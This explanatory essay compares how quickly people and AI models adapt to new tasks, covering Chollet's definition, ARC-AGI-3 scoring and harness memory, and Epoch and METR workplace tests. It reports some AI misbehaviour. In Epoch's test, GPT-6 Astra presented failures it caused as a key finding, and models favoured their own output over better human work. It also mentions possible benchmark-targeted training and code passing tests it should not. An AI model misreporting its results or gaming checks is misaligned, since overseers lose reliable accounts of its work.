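# How quickly machines and people adapt to new tasks, and whether evolution's data can be replaced

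## What does it mean to adapt to a new task?

To adapt to a new task is to become competent at it without having trained for it, using only the experience available once the task begins. People do this constantly. Someone who opens an unfamiliar board game can usually play it at a basic level within an hour, and can work out how to use a stranger's oven the same afternoon. For most of the history of artificial intelligence (AI), machines could not do this. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but it could play only chess. DeepMind's AlphaGo and AlphaZero later surpassed the best human Go players, but the AI researcher François Chollet wrote in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that he knew of no use anyone had found for them outside board games. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached Grandmaster rank at the video game StarCraft II. According to a 2026 essay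 on the forum LessWrong, *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, this took imitation of roughly 18 years of human games and then 13,300 years of play against itself. A person can become competitive in well under a year, and AlphaStar's training did not prepare it to play any other game.

People need much less practice than machines do. One popular explanation is that people never start from scratch, because hundreds of millions of years of evolution have prepared them to learn. Whether that explanation works depends a good deal on what we count as learning and how we measure the resources it takes.

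### Skill and the ability to acquire it

A person's skill is decent evidence of an ability to learn. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it using general abilities that would also help with many other tasks. Chollet points out that this inference does not hold for machines, because an engineer can build a program that plays equally well but has no general abilities.

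A tic-tac-toe program can avoid ever losing by looking up its moves in a table that lists the best reply to every position on the three-by-three board. On a four-by-four board, the same program cannot make a move, because the table has no entry for any position. A seven-year-old who lost to it all morning can start playing on the bigger board straight away. An observer could not have learned from the morning's games which of the two would be able to do that.

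A fixed table doesn't learn, so Chollet also describes one that does. It stores every situation it meets with the right action for it, and in a new situation it copies the action from the most similar one stored. With enough data, this system can master any video game for which a simulator can supply unlimited practice. More practice raises its score but doesn't improve its ability to handle something really different, which depends only on its fixed rule for judging similarity. In Chollet's terms, developers can "buy" skill with built-in knowledge or training data. OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, had played for the equivalent of 45,000 years when it beat top human players. Within days of its public release, players who weren't champions had found ways to beat it reliably.

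If an engineer studies a puzzle from an IQ test and writes a program that solves it, the engineer, not the program, has adapted to the task and shown intelligence. Chollet therefore wants tests built from tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen before.

### Chollet's definition

Chollet defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency: how well a system turns what it knows and what it experiences into new skills, across some range of tasks. What it knows at the start is its prior, meaning whatever a learner assumes or knows before it sees any data from the task, whether inborn or learned. Schematically, each task contributes

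(skill × generalization difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

and the measure averages this over the range of tasks, with more weight on the tasks people value more. The quantities other than skill come from algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of computer programs. Let S be the shortest program that performs the task well enough, and H(S) its length.

- Priors are the share of S that the learner already holds: [H(S) − H(S | learner)] ÷ H(S). Here H(S | learner) is the length of the shortest program that produces S when it can draw on the learner as it stood before any practice.
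- Experience is the relevant, new information that practice supplies. At each step one works out how much the latest data could reduce the part of S still missing, given an ideal learner, then adds up the steps and divides by H(S).
- Generalization difficulty is the share of S still missing when one has both the learner's starting state and the shortest program that does best on the practice material. It is zero if the simplest thing that works in practice also works in the test.

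That last quantity is the least intuitive, and Chollet illustrates it with points on a line. A learner is given two points, −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". A very short program fits both by labelling every point above zero "true" and the rest "false". But the next point, −0.1, is "true", so the program gets it wrong. A longer program that stored both earlier points and copied the label of the nearer one would have got it right.

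In an invented example, two learners reach the same skill at a game with a generalization difficulty of 0.5, and each starts with priors of 0.2. The quick learner needs 0.3 of experience. The slow one needs 1.8 because it has to see the same information many times before learning it. For each unit of skill, the formula gives the quick learner 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.3) = 1 and the slow one 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 1.8) = 0.25.

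Nobody can work out these quantities for a real person or a large model. Chollet concedes that fully measuring priors is impractical, and recommends comparing only systems whose priors are similar. This makes it difficult to compare people with current models, which have been trained on a large part of the internet before they attempt a new task. The formula counts that training as a prior, which lowers the score if the training is relevant to the task but barely affects it otherwise. So if a model solves a strange puzzle quickly, its intelligence in Chollet's sense depends on how much of its training data was relevant to the puzzle, which is hard to establish.

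Chollet offered the definition as a useful one but did not insist that it was the only one. In the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), one speaker doubts that the broad everyday notion of intelligence reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency, but grants that such efficiency is a manifestation of it. Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, treated quick learning as one of three ways to think about general intelligence in a 2022 interview with Daniel Filan, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*. The other two were coping with a wide range of environments and acting coherently over days, weeks or months. Ngo thinks the three belong together because memorized tricks are not enough for any of them. People's quick learning needs an explanation whatever else intelligence includes, so the disagreement has limited bearing on adaptation.

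### How a neural network learns

AlphaStar and today's language models are neural networks, whose behavior depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights (or parameters). Training changes the weights a little at a time to improve the network's outputs.

A language model's training starts with pretraining, the largest stage, in which the model learns to predict a vast body of text or other data piece by piece. Reinforcement learning (RL) comes later and works by trial and error. The model attempts tasks, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes the actions that earned reward more likely. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) describes RL as a way of manufacturing data, in which developers use computation to find good attempts and then train the model on them. This requires the model to already have some chance of finding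 a right answer. The model may make hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task, whereas a student would work a textbook problem once or twice.

In-context learning doesn't change a model's weights. A trained model given the documentation for software it has never encountered can often use that software correctly after one reading. The model computes each answer from everything in its current input, so new information there can change what it does. Once that information leaves the input, the model loses it unless someone has saved it as notes or trained the model on it.

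### Data, experience and computation

Arguments about whether machines learn efficiently often fail to distinguish three quantities. One is how much data a system needs to acquire its abilities in the first place, and a system that needs little has high training sample efficiency. Another is how much experience it uses on the new task. The third is how much computation it uses, whether during training or while working on the task.

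A system that needs a lot of training data can still learn a new task from little experience. *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* makes this point about neural networks in general, arguing that the same design can look very inefficient when it learns a task from random weights and very efficient when it adapts from a strong base. AlphaStar started with no knowledge of the world and had to learn everything from StarCraft, whereas a pretrained model reading software documentation has already learned most of what it needs.

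In games, one can measure experience by counting moves. ARC Prize, a foundation that Chollet co-founded, does this with a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. Its technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), defines action efficiency as the number of moves a player needs to solve a game on first contact. The count includes moves that explore the rules as well as moves that carry out a plan, but not reasoning between moves. The measure is very good at detecting blind trial and error. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) reports that the winning program in an early contest made nearly 350 moves in one game, clicking to no effect, before it learned which things it could click.

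The count also depends on a model's harness, the software that controls what the model sees, remembers and can do between moves. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, but still did poorly on these games. OpenAI traced much of the trouble to the harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The score tripled when the model could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. So a low score can also be a misleading measure of adaptability if the player keeps losing its memory.

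Computation can be expensive even when a model makes few moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a run in which the model generally needed fewer moves than people did. The run cost $17,332, or roughly $315 for each of the 55 games in the test set. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, and it puts the cost of the electricity equivalent of their brains' work at less than a tenth of a cent.

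Chollet's formula leaves out computation, though he mentions it, along with time, energy and risk, as something one could add. This matters because a system can often learn from less experience by doing more computation, for instance by replaying old games or imagining new ones, and people disagree about how to score that. One reader of *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* brings up AlphaZero, which trained on 40 million games against itself. Even if it had needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and could have played the rest "in its head", the reader would still regard the 40 million as an important fact about how AlphaZero learns. That seems right if the aim is to compare machines with people, but an engineer with little real data and plenty of computing power will reasonably care more about the 100 real games.

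### The argument from evolution

Learning can happen at two speeds at once. The inner loop is learning within one task or lifetime, and the outer loop is the slower process that shapes how that learning works. For an animal, the inner loop is its life and the outer loop is evolution. Each animal learns what it can and leaves more or fewer descendants, and selection gradually changes the inherited traits that later generations start learning with. For a language model, the obvious counterparts are in-context learning as the inner loop and training as the outer loop.

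The parallel is loose, and how efficiently machines seem to learn depends heavily on how it is drawn. If training corresponds to evolution, it should be expected to need enormous amounts of data, and a fair comparison with a person starts only when training ends. If it corresponds to childhood, machines look extremely wasteful with data. Ngo told Filan that training by small adjustments to the weights has properties of both. Patel leans towards childhood, arguing that the genome is far too small to hold anything like a trained network's weights.

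Those who credit evolution with the gap between people and machines are making an argument in three steps:

1. People meet new tasks with strong priors, which is why they learn so quickly.
2. Those priors came from vast, varied and adversarial experience, in which animals faced changing surroundings and had to compete with other animals that were evolving too.
3. That experience is very hard to reproduce, so machines will keep lagging behind.

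The claim about strong priors is the best supported. A learner has to assume something about its data to learn anything from it, and Chollet attributes people's efficiency to their inborn assumptions. He also holds that people acquire most of their knowledge and skills during their lives, so strong priors need not be inherited.

There is less support for the adversarial part. Ngo told Filan that the environment humans evolved in made them good at hunting, fighting and gathering resources, and much less specialized for mathematical research. This fits a competitive past, but it is about what people are good at and doesn't show whether competition made them quick to learn.

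A commenter on the blog dynomight agrees that evolution's data and computation will be "very hard to copy", but wonders whether evolution was optimizing hard for intelligence. If it wasn't, most of that data may be irrelevant, and a much smaller amount might be enough.

The evolutionary argument is meant to explain why people adapt to new tasks much faster than machines, and until 2026 they did on most tests. In March 2026 the leading models still scored below 1% on the games in *ARC-AGI-3*, all of which people can solve. By September, ARC Prize had found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. So there is no longer a gap to explain in unfamiliar games with fixed rules and definite goals. The gap in training data is still enormous, though, and people still learn from less in much ordinary work. Patel observes that an educated person can learn a new programming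 language without a hundred teachers, while AI developers still collect examples from hundreds of experts for each skill they want a model to have.

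## How well do the newest models handle unfamiliar games and puzzles?

The best AI models now complete almost every game in ARC-AGI-3, usually in fewer moves than people need. In March 2026 the leading model scored 0.5%. Scores rose partly because models improved and partly because they were allowed to keep their reasoning from one move to the next, so some of the early failures may have had more to do with memory than with learning.

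### From still puzzles to games

Chollet began the ARC-AGI series in 2019 to test how well a system handles tasks it has not practiced. The first two versions consist of still puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few before-and-after pairs of colored grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle takes a person about 30 seconds on average, according to the technical paper *ARC-AGI-3*. The puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, which came out in March 2025, take about 300 seconds because they combine several rules.

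Each ARC-AGI puzzle has its own rule, so memorized answers don't help. Willison (2024), a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes Chollet as saying that scores took four years to rise from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. Unlike the earlier models, o3 reasoned at length before it answered. By late November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results*, a running table of scores, listed GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

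These scores are weaker evidence of adaptation than they seem. A developer can have a model invent and solve similar puzzles, check the answers with a program, and train the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, the model has seen something close to almost any puzzle of this type, so a new one requires little adaptation. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened, by accident or by design. Its evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which received the grids as plain numbers with no mention of ARC. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, matching the color code in ARC puzzles. This shows that the model had trained on ARC material, much of which is public, but not that anyone had trained it on millions of imitations.

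ARC-AGI-3 replaces the static puzzles with games that the player must explore to find information. Designers made 135 games by hand. ARC Prize published 25 and keeps the rest private, with 55 for testing commercial models and 55 for a competition. The screen is a 64 by 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colors. A player has at most five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a cell, and nothing changes until the player acts. The prompt given to models at launch began "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." It included instructions for submitting a move but no hint of what winning involved.

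In the public game cd82, for example, the player has to turn a bucket and dip it in paint to reproduce a pattern in the corner of the screen. A newcomer sees only colored shapes. By pressing keys, the player learns that one key rotates something and another pours or dips, and then has to guess that the pattern in the corner is the target.

The designers relied only on what they expected every player to know: that objects persist and collide, that some things pursue goals, and how basic geometry and physics work. They left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green meaning "go". The first level of each game is easy and teaches the basic interaction, and later levels combine what the player has learned. After the first level, random play should succeed less than once in 10,000 tries.

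To check that two games were different enough, the designers asked whether a single program could solve both and still be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions joined together. If it could, the games probably had too much in common. This test applies Chollet's idea that program length can measure how much of one task carries over to another.

### How the scoring works

The score for a level depends on how many moves the player made compared with a human baseline. Let *h* be the baseline and *a* the player's own number of moves. Then

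level score = (*h* ÷ *a*)², up to a maximum of 115%

and a level that the player doesn't finish scores zero. (The equation printed in the paper applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%, but the paper's text sets the limit at 115%.)

Suppose the baseline for a level is 20 moves. A player who takes 20 moves scores 100%, one who takes 25 scores (20 ÷ 25)² = 64%, and one who takes 40 scores only 25%, because squaring the ratio makes the score fall quickly with extra moves. A player who takes 18 would score 123%, which the cap reduces to 115%. To save money, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the baseline, or 100 moves in this example. Finishing at that point would have earned only 4% for the level, but a model that is stopped also can't attempt later levels.

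Later levels count for more. In a game with six levels, the weights run from 1 to 6 and add up to 21, so a score of 64% on the third level contributes 64 × 3 ÷ 21, or about 9 percentage points, to the game's score. A second cap stops a player from making up for unfinished levels by finishing others very quickly. Someone who finishes only the first four of six levels can score at most (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) ÷ 21, or about 48%. The overall score is the average over all games.

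A score below 1% is therefore very low. If every game had six levels, a player who finished only the easy first level of each at the baseline pace would score nearly 5%.

### What "humans score 100%" means

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that humans score 100% and frontier AI scores 0.26%, but the human data show that not everyone can finish these games.

ARC Prize invited about 500 members of the public to a testing center in San Francisco, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. Each 90-minute session covered around nine games. Participants had one attempt at each game and earned a fixed fee plus $5 for each game they finished. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two people completed every level, typically out of about ten who tried. So the 100% means some people can finish each game.

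ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists all 342 plays of the 25 public games, of which 145 (42%) reached the end. All ten people who tried the game r11l finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried bp35 did. Using the same logs, OpenAI estimated that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

These figures probably understate what people could do if they had to. Staff asked participants to wrap up at 20 minutes, but the median failed attempt lasted just under six, so many people seem to have given up and moved on to another game. However, the set of games somewhat favors people, because ARC Prize had removed or revised games that too few people could finish and applied no such filter for models.

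The "median person" baseline is also more demanding than it sounds. ARC Prize first used the second-best player's number of moves on each level, but found that one lucky run could set an unreasonable standard. It then switched to the median among people who had completed the level. This excludes people who got stuck, so on hard levels the baseline reflects the better players. The baseline for the ninth and last level of bp35 comes from only two people.

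It's less clear how people would compare on the hidden games, which determine models' official scores. The technical paper describes the public games as easier than the hidden ones, but ARC Prize's later testing policy describes them as harder. GPT-5.6 Sol's results fit the paper's description, since it scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the hidden ones under the same official setup. ARC Prize has not published a full set of human results for the hidden games.

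### Early failures

In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score (0.50%), followed by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.40%), OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (0.20%) and xAI's Grok 4.20 (0.10%). OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.5, scored 0.43%. Anthropic's next model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 0.18%, lower than Opus 4.6.

ARC Prize records each game along with the model's reasoning, so people can look for the point where a model went wrong. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize staff wrote out a correct strategy for each public game, had AI coding tools compare 160 replays with those strategies, and then checked the findings by hand.

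Most often, the models identified what an action did but not what it was for. In the paint game, Opus 4.7 found by its fourth move that one key rotated the container, and by its sixth that another dipped it. It never combined the two actions to copy the pattern, and scored 0%.

The models also kept mistaking the games for ones they knew. GPT-5.5 played ls20, a game about key combinations, as if it were the arcade game Breakout, and wasted moves testing rules that did not apply. Its extensive knowledge from training was a handicap here. A person who has played Breakout could make the same mistake, but would presumably drop it sooner.

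Solving a level could also reinforce a model's mistaken interpretation of the game. Opus finished the first level of ka59 in 37 moves while wrongly interpreting a click as teleporting its character, because the level could be solved despite that mistake. The second level required the player to push shapes into matching outlines, but Opus kept clicking the targets and never recovered.

The two models had opposite weaknesses. Opus quickly settled on a theory and kept to it even when it was false. GPT-5.5 was more likely to produce the right idea but less likely to act on it. In the game ar25, where pieces move in mirror image, it identified the mirror effect but went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. The diagnosis of GPT-5.5 is a little less certain because the model did not return its reasoning in the official runs, so ARC Prize relied on separate runs that prompted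 it to describe its thinking.

In early July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, and two weeks later Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. The Decoder, a news site, reported that Opus 5 solved five games that no model had solved before, four of them at or above the human level. Opus 5 translated what it saw into algebra and worked out equations for reflections without being prompted.

### The dispute over memory

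A model can use only what is in its current input, so the designers of a harness have to decide how much of the model's earlier play to keep there.

ARC Prize's original harness discarded the private reasoning that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol do before they reply. After each move, it kept the move and any brief notes in the model's visible reply, but it deleted the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. Each picture of the screen has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the record could hold only about 42 pictures. The sixth level of the game vc33 takes people around 50 moves, which is enough to exceed the limit within one level.

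On 29 July OpenAI published results from rerunning the public games with two changes. The model kept its private reasoning, and it summarized the record when it became too long, a step OpenAI calls compaction. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text because it no longer had to work out the game again on every turn. It also finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had officially passed the first.

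ARC Prize replied that a single standard setup, without any company's special settings, is the fairest way to compare models, The Decoder reported. It was also wary of harnesses because a programmer who has seen the games can build helpful strategies into the software, and the score then measures the programmer's intelligence as well as the model's. This worry has some merit in general, but it doesn't apply well to OpenAI's two settings, because OpenAI uses both in its ordinary products and neither contains any information about how to play.

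ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model has to write down anything it will need later. The Provider Adapter harness uses each company's own memory features, which are retained reasoning and compaction for OpenAI's models. By default, neither harness lets the model run code.

The Provider Adapter seems better for comparing models with people, because the human testers could remember their plans from one move to the next. The Standard harness tests whether a model can tell which of its thoughts it will need later, which may also be worth knowing.

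### GPT-6 Astra passes the human baseline

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize tested it at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long the model reasons before it answers.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
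| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the Provider Adapter, more thinking made almost no difference. The small ups and downs may well be chance, since ARC Prize runs each test once. With the Standard harness, effort mattered a lot, but the model did better with no private reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model without private reasoning thinks in its visible reply, which the harness keeps, while a model on the low setting does some of its thinking in private and then loses it. ARC Prize doesn't offer an explanation, and a single run at each setting isn't enough to confirm this one.

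In the Provider Adapter run at maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The caps keep most of this advantage out of the score, because a player who matches the baseline on every level also scores 100%.

Once a leading model understood how a game worked, it generally needed about as few moves as people do, but until then it usually made little progress. This surprised ARC Prize, whose staff had expected models to need many more moves than people even after they learned to finish the games.

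In its notes, Astra condensed each scene into a shorthand it made up for that game. In s5i5, where the player extends, shortens and rotates colored mechanisms, it referred to each mechanism by its color number and wrote plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". Another line recorded which cell to click for each control, such as "rotate=(49,18)". In a different game, it used a few characters to record the turn, its position, that it was carrying nothing and that it was facing west. Other models had written notes too, but ARC Prize found Astra's unusually precise and dense. Such notes address the weakness ARC Prize had found in GPT-5.5, which had plenty of ideas but couldn't condense them into a plan.

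In a further experiment, ARC Prize gave Astra a place to run code, and it wrote software for each game. In tu93, a maze with guards and patrols, it started with a program for finding routes, then added others for combat, for predicting the patrols, and for comparing its predictions with what happened on screen. The human testers had no such tools, not even a scratch pad, so these runs can't be used to compare Astra with people.

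### Did the early models fail to learn or fail to remember?

Memory clearly mattered. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. It also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, as many news reports did, because Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's came from the Standard harness.

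With the Standard harness, however, neither model had access to its earlier private reasoning, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the hidden games while Astra scored 62.7%. Most of that difference must therefore come from the model. Claude Opus 5 had already reached 30.2% in July, before ARC Prize introduced the Provider Adapter. Even with access to its earlier reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% on the public games, below OpenAI's estimate for the average tester.

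Poor memory explains some of the individual failures from the spring better than others. GPT-5.5 kept reopening the question of what kind of game it was playing, as one would expect from a player who couldn't recall having settled it. Poor memory would also fit Opus 4.7's failure in ar25, where it discovered after more than 200 moves that it could shift the mirror line, then turned to imaginary rules. But it is a bad explanation for the paint game, where Opus had found both of the actions it needed within six moves. It is an even worse explanation for the teleporting mistake, since Opus remembered its theory perfectly and should have given it up.

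An experiment from before the launch suggests that older models could sometimes learn more than their scores showed. A team at Duke University built a harness that let a model search the full record of its moves by writing code. The team had worked with only three of the public games, and ARC Prize then tested the harness on the full public set. On tr87, which was not one of the three, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. On bp35, it scored 0% either way. ARC Prize took this as a sign that results from specially built harnesses don't carry over to new games. But tr87 was new to the harness, and only two of 14 people finished bp35. The results suggest that in March 2026 Opus 4.6 could learn some of these games, but not others, when it had good access to its own history.

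So better memory and better learning both contributed, but their effects can't be fully separated, because a model that quickly finds a compact description of a game has less to remember. Their shares also differ between models. Memory features added 25 points for GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games and 37 for Astra on the hidden ones, but Sol had much more room to improve afterwards.

### Where things stood in December 2026

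ARC Prize released its results for the year on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score with the Standard harness, at 81.2%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 49.8%. With the Provider Adapter, which lets each model use its own memory features, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%, and Gemini 4 Argon reached 97.5%. ARC Prize's table also lists a score of 97.7% for Fable 5.2, presumably with the Provider Adapter. The order of the models therefore depends on the harness, and the gaps between companies almost vanish with the Provider Adapter.

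Cheaper and smaller models score much lower in the same table, with Grok 4.7 at 10.1%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 5.8% and Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.8%. Doing well on the still puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 is a poor guide to doing well on the games of ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, solves 81.7% of the puzzles but scores 2.6% on the games, while Claude Sonnet 5.5, which does only slightly better on the puzzles, scores 72.4% on the games. The table doesn't give the harness for each figure, so memory could again explain some of that gap. A small system can also do well. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one, built for the ARC-AGI-3 competition, that scored 75.6% on the public leaderboard while running offline on a single graphics card.

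How well the leading scores measure adaptation depends partly on what the models had practiced beforehand. The hidden games use different mechanics from the public ones, and ARC Prize requires companies not to retain them. But a developer could still invent thousands of games in the same format and train on those, as ARC Prize suspects happened with the still puzzles. If developers did this with the games, the models had stronger priors than the scores alone would suggest, and Chollet's formula would give them less credit. But the human testers had presumably played video games before, too. Chollet had said in the spring, according to Semafor, that any rapid improvement on ARC-AGI-3 would be real progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which ARC Prize defines as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can.

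ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone but does not consider it AGI. It describes the test as tightly bounded in scope and format, with deterministic rules and closed-ended goals. Deterministic rules make learning much easier because the same move in the same situation always has the same effect, so a careful player can often settle a question with one experiment. Each game also has a definite end, and reaching a new level confirms that the player has done the right thing. The player can think for as long as it likes between moves. Few of these advantages exist in real jobs or in robotics.

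The next version, ARC-AGI-4, is due in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will target what ARC Prize calls the "invention gap", with tasks that can't be solved without new ideas. In September, ARC Prize had said it was looking for ways to evaluate open-ended innovation and AI systems that improve themselves. A human baseline for such tasks may be hard to establish, because most people come up with few new ideas in a 90-minute session.

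## Where do machines still learn new work more slowly than people?

Models still fall behind people at new work when they can't quickly tell whether they are doing it well. Offices, laboratories and roads don't have the fixed rules and quick feedback of the ARC-AGI-3 games.

In Slay the Spire, a strategy game about building a deck of cards, a player can choose well and still lose to a bad draw. The research group Epoch AI had models play it by clicking on the screen. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GPT-6 Astra won 98% of runs at base difficulty, six months after the leading models had struggled to win at all. But at the hardest difficulty, the best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, won only 20% of runs, while top human players win an estimated 85%.

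Models learn a lot about this game in training because it is nearly ten years old, so the researchers also ran tests on its sequel, which came out in 2026. Astra won 35% of runs at the sequel's hardest setting, which is easier than the original's, while top players win about 95%. Astra evidently didn't depend entirely on training data about the older game. The human figures come from experts with long practice, so we can infer little from them about how quickly a beginner would catch up with the model.

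### Epoch AI's test on its own jobs

Epoch AI, which publishes research on trends in AI, tested in October 2026 whether six models could do its staff's work. It gave them 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Each model received about as much context as a new hire would, along with a workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

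*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) scores a model by the share of items it satisfies on a rubric that Epoch would also apply to an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand over the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported averages of 82% for Fable 5.2 and 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's general index of AI capabilities. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center.

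In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This preference seriously hinders learning, because a model that can't identify the better of two reports won't improve by comparing them.

In an example from October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A careful researcher would have wondered why so many runs had no answer. In another task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style to work from but produced a chart with too much information. An Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple one.

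The test holds models that are new to the job to a standard that employees have had time to learn, and a new hire might also fail some of these tasks at first. It therefore measures how far models are from doing the job, which is only indirect evidence of how fast they learn. Epoch also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. If Epoch drops each task that models master, models will always fail most of the tasks that remain.

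### Tasks that take a skilled person a day

Models' results are much more impressive on tasks with answers that a program can check. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a large set of these tasks, mostly in software, and has models attempt the same ones. A model's time horizon is the time people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. The leading horizon was about an hour in March 2025. It doubles about every 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold growth a year. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested.

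A horizon is not a length of task that a model can reliably handle. METR's original method fits a curve of the form

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^β)

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* the time a skilled person needs, *h* the horizon, and β a number that sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. If β were 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 7 hours or less. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains why it doesn't report a horizon for 99% success. Measuring one would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and it is hard to time people reliably on such tasks.

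METR also describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than most paid work, which tends to involve other people and goals that no program can score. The agents it tested did worse on messier tasks. In later work, agents did substantially worse when METR judged the result as a whole instead of by automatic tests, which code can pass even when a colleague would reject it.

### Why automatic checks favor machines

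Reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt a model makes. If a program can do the scoring, developers can give the model millions of rounds of practice at little cost. Practice is slow and expensive when only an expert can judge the attempt, or when the outcome takes months to emerge.

The check also helps while the model is working. A model writing software can run the code, read the error message and try again, perhaps fifty times in an hour. Astra got no such error message in its pilot experiment because the software ran as Astra had instructed, and only judgment could have revealed that the setup was wrong.

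Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress sped up on three measures that mostly cover programming and mathematics. It did not find a speed-up on WeirdML V2, which tests models on unusual machine-learning problems in a setup that developers have not focused on in training. But WeirdML V2 has only about a year of results from before the first reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a real speed-up there.

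Some of METR's newer tasks call for judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Kinniment and colleagues nevertheless found models improving on tasks that are hard to score, so the weakness is not permanent.

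Models can struggle with new work even when they can check their progress automatically. Epoch AI's InnovationEval asks models to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they have never seen. The target was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models could measure how much each technique they proposed improved performance. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that the best attempts achieved only 15% of the original technique's gains, even after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

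People may not do much better on average. The paper's technique became the target because it worked, and the comparison leaves out researchers whose ideas failed. To show that people are quicker, Epoch would have to give other researchers the same starting point and budget. The result still helps us understand models because it separates checking an idea from having one. Running thousands of trials can improve a program bit by bit when each trial uses few resources, but this helps less when each uses many and most of the difficulty lies in deciding what to try.

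### Finishing a whole project

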